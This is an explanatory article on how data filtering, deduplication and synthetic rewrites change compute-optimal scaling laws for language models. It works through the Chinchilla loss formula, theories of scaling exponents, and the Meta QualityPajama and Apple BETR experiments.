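# How data quality and synthetic data change compute-optimal scaling

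## How a compute budget is divided between model size and text

Compute-optimal scaling means dividing a fixed amount of computation between the size of a language model and the amount of text it trains on, so that the trained model predicts text as well as possible. A larger model needs more computation to train on each word, so the same budget covers less text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company DeepMind, gave the best-known answer, which is about 20 tokens of text for each model parameter. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets.

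They derived that ratio from one mixture of web pages, books, news and code, in runs that did not repeat the corpus. Developers now filter their text more strictly, train on it several times, and have other models rewrite it, so the same ratio may not hold. This matters outside engineering too, because forecasters use training compute to predict what models will be able to do, and some laws impose duties on any model trained with more than a set amount of compute.

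### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A language model is a function that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The model's size, N, is its number of parameters. As it trains, the model reads text in batches, and after each batch an algorithm slightly adjusts every parameter to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. D is the number of tokens the model processes during training.

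The web corpus used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) averaged 1.4 tokens per word. The figure depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Earlier scaling studies neglected this dependence, according to *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026), which measures text in bytes instead.

The loss, L, measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, taken over a large body of text, preferably text that the model has not trained on. A loss of 1.96 means that the geometric mean of these probabilities is about one in seven. Some papers report bits per byte, a version of the loss that can be compared across models with different tokenizers.

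Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan and colleagues estimated it with a simple count. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter, or 2N per token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, 4N, because it requires two such products per parameter. The total is 6N for each token, and so

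C ≈ 6ND.

The 6ND count leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, such as the part that grows with the length of the passage the model is reading. For models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues found that a fuller count came to between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. In an example from the European Commission's guidelines on AI models, which PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces, 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens give 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches the formula. The formula applies to dense models, which use every parameter in every prediction.

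### The loss formula and the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues modeled the loss at the end of training as a sum:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss floor, the loss that even a perfect model would have because the preceding text never fully determines what comes next. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, which prevents it from representing every pattern in language. B/D^β is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) interpret the three terms the same way in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*.

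The coefficients A and B set the starting size of the two penalties, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink. With β at 0.366, for instance, doubling the text removes about 22 percent of the text penalty, and the next doubling removes 22 percent of what is left. As a simplification, the formula uses the same text penalty for small and large models.

For a fixed C, choosing N also settles D, since D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula leaves N as the only unknown. As N rises from a small value, the size penalty falls and the text penalty grows, so the loss goes down, reaches a minimum and climbs again. Setting the derivative to zero locates the minimum:

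αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

At that point, making the model one percent larger would lower the size penalty by exactly as much as the accompanying one percent cut in text would raise the text penalty. Solving for N and D gives

N = G(C/6)^a and D = (1/G)(C/6)^b,

where a = β/(α+β), b = α/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The exponents a and b add up to one because N times D must equal C/6. E no longer appears in the formulas. The penalty exponents also swap places, so β, which belongs to the text penalty, is the numerator of the exponent for model size. If more text removes the text penalty quickly, a growing budget needs relatively little extra text, and more of the budget can go into parameters.

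Dividing D by N gives the tokens-per-parameter ratio, (1/G²)(C/6)^(b−a). When α and β are equal, compute cancels and the best ratio is (B/A)^(1/α) at every budget. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) takes α and β to be one third, which makes the ratio the cube of B/A. A 10 percent rise in B relative to A would then raise the best ratio by a third, so even a modest effect of the text on the coefficients could change it substantially.

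### The Kaplan rule and the Chinchilla rule

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published the first widely used allocation rule in 2020. They trained models on pages that Reddit users had linked to and concluded that, as compute C grows, the best parameter count N grows as C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens D only as C^0.27. On that estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five and a half times larger and use less than twice as much text. Developers followed this rule. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter.

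Hoffmann and colleagues revisited the question with more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, which they trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways:

- They trained each of a range of model sizes for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. This gave a = 0.50.
- They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, varied the model size within each, and fitted a parabola to find the size with the lowest loss. This gave a = 0.49.
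- They fitted the loss formula to all the final losses together, which gave a = 0.46.

All of these are close to one half, so parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate: ten times the compute calls for roughly three times as many of each. The 20-to-1 rule comes from the level at which they do so. By the first method, a model of 1 billion parameters should train on 20.2 billion tokens and one of 10 billion parameters on 205 billion. (Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap between their result and the 2020 one partly to the learning-rate schedule, which Kaplan and colleagues had not matched to the length of each run.)

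DeepMind then tested the prediction at full scale. The estimated best model size for Gopher's compute budget was 40 to 70 billion parameters. DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent correctly and Gopher 60.0 percent. On BIG-bench, a varied set of reasoning and language tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1 percent and Gopher 54.4 percent.

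The split may not account for all of that gain. Chinchilla also had a different optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), a modified tokenizer and a slightly different mix of text, and there were only two runs of this size to compare. A smaller trial isolates the split better. At 10^21 FLOP, the researchers trained two models with the same ratio of depth to width, one with 4.74 billion parameters, near the size Kaplan's rule recommends, and one with 2.80 billion, near their own recommendation. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

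### A worked example at 10^24 FLOP

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues printed for the loss formula imply about 70 tokens per parameter, at odds with their own rule, because their fitting procedure stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published figure and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

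These values give a = 0.513, b = 0.487 and G ≈ 0.12. For a budget of 10^24 FLOP, C/6 is 1.67 × 10^23, and the formulas for the best split give N ≈ 96 billion parameters and D ≈ 1.74 trillion tokens, or about 18 tokens per parameter. At 1.4 tokens per word, the text is about 1.2 trillion words long. The size penalty is 0.073 and the text penalty is 0.069, and adding the floor gives a loss of 1.96. The same constants give the following losses for other ways of dividing this budget.

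| Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter | Size penalty | Text penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 7.0 | 290 | 0.118 | 0.042 | 1.977 |
| 48 | 3.5 | 73 | 0.093 | 0.054 | 1.964 |
| 96 | 1.7 | 18 | 0.073 | 0.069 | 1.960 |
| 192 | 0.87 | 4.5 | 0.057 | 0.090 | 1.964 |
| 383 | 0.43 | 1.1 | 0.045 | 0.115 | 1.978 |

For a fixed compute budget, loss changes little near the best model size. A model half or twice that size reaches a loss that the best split would reach with about 85 percent of the compute. Being off by a factor of four wastes considerably more compute, and Gopher, trained on about one token per parameter, was off by roughly that much. The corrected formula gives Gopher a text penalty of 0.132 and a size penalty of 0.050. For Chinchilla, the penalties are 0.075 and 0.081, respectively.

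The optimal ratio of tokens to parameters is also hard to measure, because quite different splits produce nearly the same loss. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) obtained a ratio of about 20 under three different ways of counting the models' parameters. For budgets of 10^26 FLOP or more, however, Besiroglu and colleagues found their fit compatible with any ratio from 4 to 40. The optimum also considers only training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that many developers deliberately overtrain, giving a small model far more text than the rule prescribes because it will be cheaper to run.

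### What the rule assumes about text

In the loss formula, D is only the number of tokens. This assumes, among other things, that all the text comes from one source, or at least from one mixture in constant proportions. The Chinchilla runs used MassiveText, a DeepMind collection. Web pages made up 45 percent of the training tokens and books 30 percent, and the rest came from news, code, Wikipedia and C4, a second web corpus.

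Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the fixed-budget experiment on C4 alone and on computer code alone. They found a = 0.50 and a = 0.53, and took this as a sign that their results do not depend on the dataset as long as training lasts less than one pass over it. The exponents don't fully support that conclusion, because they determine only how fast N and D grow with compute. The optimal number of tokens per parameter also depends on G, so two datasets could have the same exponents but different optimal ratios.

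The rule also assumes that text never runs out. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier scaling laws make this assumption, even though by Hoffmann's own projection a model with 1 trillion parameters needs 21.2 trillion tokens. The rule further assumes that every token is new to the model and equally useful, whether it comes from a textbook or an advertisement. Chinchilla's training departed slightly from the assumption of new tokens, because its 1.4 trillion tokens included 1.24 passes through the main web collection and 3.4 through Wikipedia.

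Current practice departs from these assumptions much further. One way is through filtering, which removes documents that a rule or a trained classifier rates as poor, and deduplication, which removes copies and near-copies. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced Gopher, reports that DeepMind had already removed duplicates and non-English documents from MassiveText and applied an additional quality filter to its main web collection, because it considered most web text too poor to train on. The 20-to-1 rule therefore describes text filtered to one particular degree. Lovelace and colleagues call present-day filtering aggressive and say that good text has become the bottleneck even though raw text is plentiful. A stricter filter may make the average token more useful, but it leaves fewer tokens to train on.

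A developer who has too few tokens can repeat them. One pass over the corpus is an epoch, and k epochs over U unique tokens make D = kU. A model presumably learns less from the second reading of a page than from the first, so researchers use effective tokens, the number of fresh tokens that would have produced the same loss. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) accounts for this by replacing D in the loss formula with U + ηD′, where D′ is the number of additional tokens from repeating or paraphrasing the original text, and η, a number between 0 and 1, is how much each additional token is worth in fresh tokens.

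The other remedy is to instruct a language model to rewrite natural documents, for example in the style of an encyclopedia article, a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, call these rewrites a standard ingredient of training corpora. The rewrite fraction, f, is the share of training tokens that comes from rewrites.

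Rewriting text uses part of the compute budget, because the rewriting model has to read each original and write the new version. If that model has N_r parameters and its rewrites are as long as the originals, each rewritten token takes 4N_r operations. When rewrites make up a fraction f of the training tokens, the budget becomes C = 6ND + 4N_r fD. If the rewriter is as large as the model being trained and the corpus consists entirely of rewrites, rewriting takes two thirds as much compute as training.

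## What theory predicts when the text gets better

Better text may make every token more useful by a constant factor, which lowers the coefficient B in the loss formula, or it may change the exponents α and β. A constant factor changes the best tokens-per-parameter ratio by the same proportion at every compute budget, while the effect of new exponents depends on the budget. Theorists have linked the exponents to the structure of the text, but developers can't yet use these theories to predict whether a particular kind of cleaning will raise or lower them.

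### A constant gain per token

Suppose that a filter makes every remaining token worth q tokens of the original text, whatever the size of the model or the corpus. D tokens then do the work of qD, and the loss becomes

L = E + A/N^α + B/(qD)^β.

The model still has to process every token, so training still costs C = 6ND. Written in effective tokens, D_e = qD, the same budget is

6ND_e = qC.

This is the allocation problem for ordinary text, with a budget of qC instead of C. The lowest loss a developer can reach with C on the better text therefore equals the lowest loss reachable with qC on ordinary text. The compute multiplier is exactly q, at every budget and for any values of α and β.

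The best model size is also the one for a budget of qC, which is N = G(qC/6)^a, or q^a times the old size. Since the real budget has not grown, D has to shrink by the same factor. The best tokens-per-parameter ratio therefore changes by a factor of

q^(−2a) = q^(−2β/(α+β)),

which is about 1/q when α and β are close. With the corrected Chinchilla constants and q = 2, the factor is 0.49. Applied to the earlier example of 10^24 FLOP, it gives these results:

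| Text and split | Compute (FLOP) | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, best split | 10^24 | 96 | 1.74 | 18 | 1.960 |
| q = 2, old split | 10^24 | 96 | 1.74 | 18 | 1.944 |
| q = 2, new best split | 10^24 | 137 | 1.22 | 8.9 | 1.943 |
| q = 2, half the compute | 5 × 10^23 | 96 | 0.87 | 9.1 | 1.960 |

The best ratio falls by half because part of the gain is best used to train a larger model. Very little of the gain depends on this, since a developer who kept the old ratio would still have a compute multiplier of 1.91. Alternatively, the developer could use the whole gain to reduce compute, reaching the old loss by training the same 96-billion-parameter model on half as much text.

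A constant q is exactly right if the filter removes only text the model learns nothing from. If that text makes up a quarter of the tokens, removing it gives q = 4/3. A constant q is less plausible when the filter changes the subject matter or style of the corpus, since small and large models may not benefit equally. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, describe several earlier scaling laws that treat quality mainly as a change to the token count or to β, and object that cleaning also changes A, α and E.

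### A change in the exponents

At the best split, the tokens-per-parameter ratio is proportional to C^(b−a). Writing a and b in terms of the penalty exponents gives

D/N ∝ C^((α−β)/(α+β)).

The power of C in this formula is the drift exponent. When α is larger than β, the exponent is positive, and a growing budget should go disproportionately into text. The corrected Chinchilla constants give a drift exponent of −0.025, so the best ratio falls by about 11 percent for every hundredfold rise in compute.

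Ardalani and colleagues obtained drift exponents between 0.045 and 0.402 for five differently cleaned versions of the same web text. For every hundredfold rise in compute, the best ratio rises 1.2-fold with an exponent of 0.045 and 6.4-fold with 0.402. If the best ratio were 20 at 10^22 FLOP, it would be about 30 at 10^26 FLOP with the smaller exponent and about 810 with the larger.

The exponents also determine how fast the loss improves. If the developer uses the best split at every budget, both penalties shrink in proportion to C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β). With the corrected constants, γ is 0.178. If better text changes only the coefficients, γ stays the same, so a forecaster can measure the compute multiplier in a small experiment and apply it to a large run. If it changes the exponents so that γ becomes γ′, the multiplier varies with compute in proportion to C^(γ′/γ − 1).

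For example, suppose a new filter has a compute multiplier of 2 at 10^20 FLOP. If the filter changed only the coefficients, the multiplier would still be 2 at 10^26 FLOP. If it also raised β by 10 percent, the multiplier would grow to 3.8. If it instead lowered β by 10 percent, the multiplier would fall to 0.98, and the filter would no longer help.

Larger exponents do not guarantee a lower loss at practical compute budgets. In the fits by Ardalani and colleagues, corpora with larger exponents also tended to have larger coefficients, which still counteracted the benefit of the larger exponents at around 10^24 FLOP.

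### Exponents from the geometry of the data

One theory derives the exponents from the number of independent ways the data can vary. A neural network turns each passage of text into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. The points for real text may all lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold, much as a winding mountain road is a one-dimensional path through three-dimensional space. The manifold's intrinsic dimension, d, is the number of independent directions in which one can move along it.

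Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, argue that a model uses its parameters to cut the manifold into small cells and makes a simple approximation within each:

- With N parameters, the model can manage about N cells. If each cell has width w, N is proportional to w^(−d), so halving the width takes 2^d times as many parameters.
- Many networks approximate a smooth function by linear pieces. The error of a linear piece is proportional to w².
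- The excess loss is proportional to the square of that error, w⁴, which equals N^(−4/d) up to a constant.

The predicted exponent is therefore α ≈ 4/d. Strictly, 4/d is a lower limit, because a model can learn faster if the function has special structure, such as separate parts that depend on different inputs.

The prediction worked well where the researchers controlled the dimension. They had a randomly initialized "teacher" network compute a function of between 2 and 19 inputs, trained "student" networks of various sizes to imitate it, and found that 4/α closely matched the dimension they measured inside the students. The match was poorer for language. The size exponent that Kaplan and colleagues had reported for language models, 0.076, implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 in a small version of GPT-2. That result is consistent with the lower limit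 but doesn't confirm the equality, and their measurement method becomes unreliable above about 20 dimensions. The estimate of 53 also depends on a formula without a loss floor. The corrected Chinchilla formula has a floor and gives an α of 0.348, which would imply a dimension of only 11.5.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the argument from parameters to data. The distance between a new point on the manifold and the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so β should also be inversely proportional to d. In the simplified linear models they solved exactly, α and β are equal, so the drift exponent is zero. On this account, cleaning that lowers the dimension of the text would make the loss fall faster with compute without making the best ratio drift.

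In their experiments, switching to a different dataset or adding noise to the inputs changed the exponents strongly, but merging image categories into broader ones did not.

### Exponents from the frequency of patterns

A second theory starts from the observation that a few patterns in text are very common and many are rare. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the i-th most common word has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+s)), where s is positive. Rare words make up more of the text when s is smaller.

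*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) analyzes a learner that only memorizes. Each example has one feature, and the learner answers correctly if it has seen that feature before. After n examples, it has probably seen all features with a probability above 1/n. Under Zipf's law, where the k-th most common feature has probability proportional to k^(−(1+s)), there are about n^(1/(1+s)) of these. The learner fails on the rest, so its error is proportional to their combined probability, n^(−s/(1+s)), a power law whose exponent depends only on s. With m equally common features, the error would instead fall exponentially, as e^(−n/m). *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) reaches both results.

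Hutter presented this as a toy model and warned that nothing yet indicated its results would transfer to real networks. Language, for example, has nested structure, and a learner that has to infer nested rules may behave differently. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) presents a theory in which data with such rules can produce an S-shaped learning curve.

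Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, applied the idea to what a language model learns. They suppose that its knowledge consists of separate facts and skills, which they call quanta, that the frequencies with which prediction calls on them follow Zipf's law, and that models learn the most useful ones first. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a model with N parameters has room for a number of quanta proportional to N. The loss from the missing ones is proportional to N^(−s), so α = s. If the model also needs a minimum number of examples of each quantum, Hutter's reasoning gives β = s/(1+s), and therefore

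β = α/(1+α).

This makes β smaller than α in every case, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters should rise with compute. With α at 0.348, the formula predicts a β of 0.258, and the best ratio should roughly double for every hundredfold increase in compute. The corrected Chinchilla fit has a β of 0.366, slightly larger than α, which suggests the ratio should fall slightly as compute grows. Bordelon et al. (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, modeled the training process instead and, like the formula, favored increasing training steps faster than parameters.

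Michaud and colleagues tested their model on an artificial task with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed Zipf's law. Networks learned each subtask rather suddenly, but the loss averaged over all subtasks followed a smooth power law. They also sorted the predictions of real language models into clusters that seemed to represent skills. The cluster sizes roughly followed a power law consistent with the measured exponent for model size, though Michaud and colleagues call this finding tentative. For most tokens, the prediction improved at several model sizes, so a single prediction seems to draw on many skills.

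### Why cleaning could push either way

Neither theory predicts how a given kind of cleaning will change d or s. Ardalani and colleagues illustrate the problem with two standard steps. Removing garbled text takes away meaningless variation, which should lower the dimension of the manifold and raise the exponents. Removing duplicates may expand the manifold, which would lower the exponents. The two steps also conflict under the frequency theory. Garbled strings are rare patterns, so removing them should thin out the tail of the distribution and raise s, while deduplication removes copies of the most common patterns, which flattens the distribution and lowers s. Most cleaning pipelines include both steps, so the net effect would depend on how much garbled and duplicated text the raw corpus contained.

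Even these directions are uncertain. If garbled text is impossible to learn from, removing it may raise q without changing the exponents. In Hutter's model the exponent depends on the rare patterns, so deduplication that affected only the most common ones would change a coefficient but not the exponent.

The available test does not favor the frequency theory. Ardalani and colleagues measured how steeply token frequencies fell in 12 filtered corpora and compared the results with the fitted exponents. If steeper distributions produced larger exponents, the correlations would be positive. They were −0.37 for α and about zero for β. Single tokens are a crude substitute for facts and skills, however, so the theory could still hold for longer patterns. (Theories of repeated training on model output rely on the same tail of rare patterns, which synthetic text tends to cut off.)

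Both theories are also limited in a more basic way, because they mostly derive α by assuming unlimited text and β by assuming a model of unlimited size, while a developer with a fixed budget has limited amounts of both. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists at least three competing explanations of scaling laws and describes the underlying factors as poorly understood. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) still described it as unclear how such theories apply to language models.

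### Compressibility as an early test

*gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws* (Pandey, 2024) tests whether the compressibility of text can predict its scaling exponents, without a theory of where those exponents come from. Pandey measured compressibility with gzip, a common program that shortens files by exploiting repeated strings. The measure is the ratio of compressed size to original size, so a higher ratio means the text is harder to compress.

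Pandey wrote artificial grammars of increasing complexity and generated a corpus from each. The simplest grammar had 3 grammatical categories and 20 words, and its text compressed to about 11% of its original size. The most complex had 100 categories and 2,000 words, and its text compressed to 61%. On each corpus, Pandey trained models of six sizes, from about 4 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on six amounts of text, from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Pandey then fitted the loss formula separately for each corpus.

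Both exponents fell as the text became harder to compress. Between the simplest and the most complex grammar, α fell from 1.05 to 0.56 and β from 1.31 to 0.14. Because β fell much further, the drift exponent rose from −0.11 to 0.60, so for the harder text the optimal allocation shifted toward tokens and away from parameters as compute grew. The exponents still shifted when Pandey kept the number of words constant and varied the rest of the grammar. They changed little across grammars that differed in structure but had similar compressibility.

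These fits are weak evidence about the best ratio for real models. Of the 36 combinations of model size and amount of text tested on each corpus, only one reached 20 tokens per parameter. For four of the five corpora with published constants, the fitted loss floor, E, is negative, which is impossible for a real loss, and for one it is about −1,700. An error in E distorts the other constants. Pandey also compressed each sequence separately, so the measure cannot detect documents repeated across a corpus, which deduplication removes.

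Code compresses better than ordinary prose, so Pandey predicted that code models should have more parameters and train on less text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. By a rough estimate, developers could have matched StarCoder, an open code model, with 24 percent less compute by doing this. The earlier Chinchilla experiment on code weakly supports the prediction, with a = 0.53.

Later and larger experiments contradict the prediction. *Scaling Laws for Code* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used 420 models to fit a separate law to each of seven programming languages. Python had the highest loss floor, which makes it the least predictable of the seven, but it also had the largest exponents, whereas Pandey's trend implies it should have had the smallest. The comparison is indirect because a fitted loss floor and a compression ratio are different measures.

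Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested the best ratio more directly in *Scaling Laws for Code*, a different paper with the same main title. They trained 117 models of 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on up to 128 billion tokens of code and obtained α = 0.485 and β = 0.298. These values give a drift exponent of 0.24, so the best ratio triples for every hundredfold rise in compute. They then trained three more models on a larger budget of 5.36 × 10^21 FLOP each. The loss was 0.2568 at 20 tokens per parameter, 0.2538 at 150 and 0.2585 at 424. There was only one run at each ratio and the differences are small, but the lowest loss was at 150, close to the optimum the fitted law had predicted. The law was less accurate away from the optimum, wrongly predicting a lower loss at 424 than at 20.

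Luo and colleagues attribute this need for text to the repetitiveness of code. A model soon learns the common patterns and then needs much more text to encounter anything new. Repetition also makes code easy to compress, so the property that Pandey expected to favor parameters seems here to favor text.

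## Experiments that fit a separate scaling law to each corpus

Researchers can measure how training text changes the scaling formula by training a range of models on each of several corpora, fitting the formula to each corpus separately and comparing the constants. Two large studies did this and reached opposite conclusions about the best number of tokens per parameter. Ardalani and colleagues, at Meta, found that it differs by a factor of up to 182 between cleaned versions of the same web text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), from Apple, found that it was 10 to 12 for every method of selecting text.

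The Apple result is better supported, because the variation in the Meta study depends on extrapolating far beyond the largest runs and on estimates of the loss floor that the runs could barely constrain.

### The QualityPajama corpora

Ardalani and colleagues built QualityPajama, a set of 23 corpora made from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They started with about 3 trillion tokens of English text, applied common filters one after another and saved the result at several stages. Fourteen of the corpora came from these filters:

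- A content filter removed pages with offensive language.
- An "aesthetic" filter removed pages with placeholder text, fragments of computer code or an unusual mix of characters.
- A third step sorted pages by PageRank, a score based on links from other pages.
- Deduplication removed exact copies or, at looser settings, near-copies as well.
- A last step sorted pages by average sentence length.

The strictest sequence left about 1 percent of the original text. For the other nine corpora, a language model with 7 billion parameters rewrote web pages as encyclopedia-style articles, as questions and answers, or as textbook chapters. Rewrites made up 33, 67 or 100 percent of each corpus.

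The researchers trained over 2,000 models, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, on 100 million to 200 billion tokens. No run repeated any text. They measured each model's loss on held-out web pages and on other kinds of English text, such as court opinions, medical papers and film subtitles. They then fitted the loss formula separately for each corpus.

All five constants changed from corpus to corpus, but stricter filtering did not consistently raise or lower them. For example, the size exponent α rose when the researchers removed offensive pages, fell with the aesthetic filter, fell again when they kept only pages with a high PageRank, and rose with deduplication.

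To illustrate this for a large model, they calculated how best to split the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP) between model size and training tokens. Meta trained that model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Across five of the filtered corpora, the best model size differed by up to 14-fold, the best number of tokens by up to 13-fold, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters by up to 182-fold.

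Runs on the filtered corpora used at most 8 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, or about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, so the calculation extrapolates compute by a factor of at least 19,000. The drift exponent is the power of compute by which the best ratio grows, and an error of 0.1 in it changes the extrapolated ratio 2.7-fold. Errors of this size seem likely, because a second list of exponents in the paper gives a drift exponent of 0.16 instead of 0.045 for the least filtered of the five corpora, and 0.25 instead of 0.38 for the one without exact duplicates.

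The constants printed in the paper's charts don't reproduce the 182-fold spread either. At the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, they give a best ratio of about 40 tokens per parameter for the least filtered corpus and about 300,000 for the same text without offensive pages. The second ratio would mean training a model of 4.5 billion parameters on 1.4 quadrillion tokens, about 90 times as many as Meta used for Llama. These figures are rough because the constants are rounded, and Besiroglu and colleagues showed that rounding the data exponent was enough to spoil the published Chinchilla fit. But rounding can't explain a gap this large.

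For the least filtered corpus, the same constants imply a loss of about 12 at 10^20 FLOP, which is about what a model would get by giving equal probability to all 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary. This may be because the researchers averaged each constant separately over the test sets, which would produce a formula that fits none of them.

### Apple's data-matching experiments

Apple's researchers wanted to know whether a model does better on a benchmark if its training text resembles that benchmark. Their selection method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), has three steps:

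1. An existing model converts 10 million web documents and thousands of benchmark questions into lists of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists.
2. Each question ranks all the documents by similarity. A document's score is the best rank it receives from any question.
3. A small, fast classifier learns to recognize the top tenth of these documents, and the researchers use it to score the whole pool.

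They then kept the top 10 percent of tokens. One version, BETR-Core, targeted the ten benchmarks used for the main evaluation, taking only questions from their training sets. Another, BETR-Noncore, targeted 39 other benchmarks. They drew text from two pools of web pages, DCLM-RefinedWeb with 24 trillion tokens and Nemotron-CC with 6.3 trillion, of which 1.9 trillion are rewrites. They compared these versions with each unfiltered pool, a strong existing filter called DCLM-Baseline, and the part of Nemotron-CC that its creators had labeled high-quality.

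The researchers trained 53 models on each of 11 corpora, with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters and 1.1 to 152 billion training tokens. The largest run used 6 × 10^21 FLOP. Simple text gives a low loss however useful it is for training, so corpora can't be ranked by the loss on their own text. The researchers therefore fitted the scaling formula to the loss on correct benchmark answers, converted that loss into accuracy, and calculated how much compute each corpus needed to reach the same accuracy. The table gives compute multipliers relative to the unfiltered pool.

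| Pool | Selection | Average of ten benchmarks | ARC-Easy (school science) | PIQA (everyday physics) | WinoGrande (pronouns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-RefinedWeb | DCLM-Baseline | 2.6 | 10.2 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| DCLM-RefinedWeb | BETR-Noncore | 3.1 | 13.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| DCLM-RefinedWeb | BETR-Core | 4.7 | 17.9 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| Nemotron-CC | Labeled high-quality | 1.7 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron-CC | DCLM-Baseline | 1.9 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
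| Nemotron-CC | BETR-Noncore | 3.0 | 6.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Nemotron-CC | BETR-Core | 4.7 | 10.4 | 9.5 | 1.8 |

The multipliers depend heavily on the test. On Nemotron-CC, BETR-Noncore text made training far more efficient for school science but less than half as efficient for everyday physics. Gains on the targeted benchmarks also did not always carry over to others. Models of about 7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens from DCLM-RefinedWeb averaged 44.2 on the 39 other benchmarks with either BETR-Core or unfiltered text, and 46.4 with BETR-Noncore text.

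The best tokens-per-parameter ratio stayed around 10 to 12 for every selection method in both pools, with no significant trend between 10^19 and 10^22 FLOP. The difference from Chinchilla's ratio of 20 is little evidence of an effect of text quality, since the unfiltered pools also had ratios of 10 to 12. The tokenizer may explain part of the difference. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* found that the best number of bytes per parameter stays nearly constant across tokenizers, so the best number of tokens per parameter depends on how much text each token holds.

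If selection made each token more useful by a constant factor, a gain of 4.7 would cut the best ratio almost fivefold, so a stable ratio would be surprising. Apple's researchers measured the ratio on each corpus's own held-out text and the gain on benchmarks, so the two are not directly comparable, but their published ARC-Easy constants allow a comparison on a single test. At 10^21 FLOP, those constants give about 5 tokens per parameter for both unfiltered Nemotron-CC and the BETR-Core selection, even though the selection has a compute multiplier of 10.4. The constants have wide error margins, so this result is only suggestive. If it is right, well-chosen text lowers the size penalty as well as the text penalty, which fits Ardalani and colleagues' objection to laws that treat quality as a change in the number of tokens.

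### How a low floor can imitate a low exponent

The fitted loss floors point to the likely source of the disagreement. The five filtered QualityPajama corpora have a fitted floor E between 0.05 and 0.50 and a text exponent β between 0.16 and 0.23. Unfiltered Common Crawl, the Meta study's baseline for the rewrites, has a floor of 1.42 and a β of 0.32. In the Apple study, the fits to each corpus's own text for four levels of filtering on Nemotron-CC have floors between 1.29 and 1.69 and β between 0.31 and 0.34.

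A fit can confuse the floor with the exponent. Suppose the true floor is E but the fit sets it too low by an amount Δ. Some other term has to account for the missing Δ, and if the text term does so, it has to describe P + Δ instead of the true text penalty P. More text shrinks P but leaves Δ unchanged, so the sum falls more slowly than P alone. The apparent exponent is

β′ = βP/(P + Δ).

With the constants for unfiltered Common Crawl, P is 2.59 at 10 billion tokens. Lowering the floor from 1.42 to 0.05 (Δ = 1.37) reduces the exponent from 0.32 to 0.21. At 40 billion tokens, where P is 1.66, the same change reduces it to 0.18, which is close to the values for the filtered corpora even though the text is unchanged.

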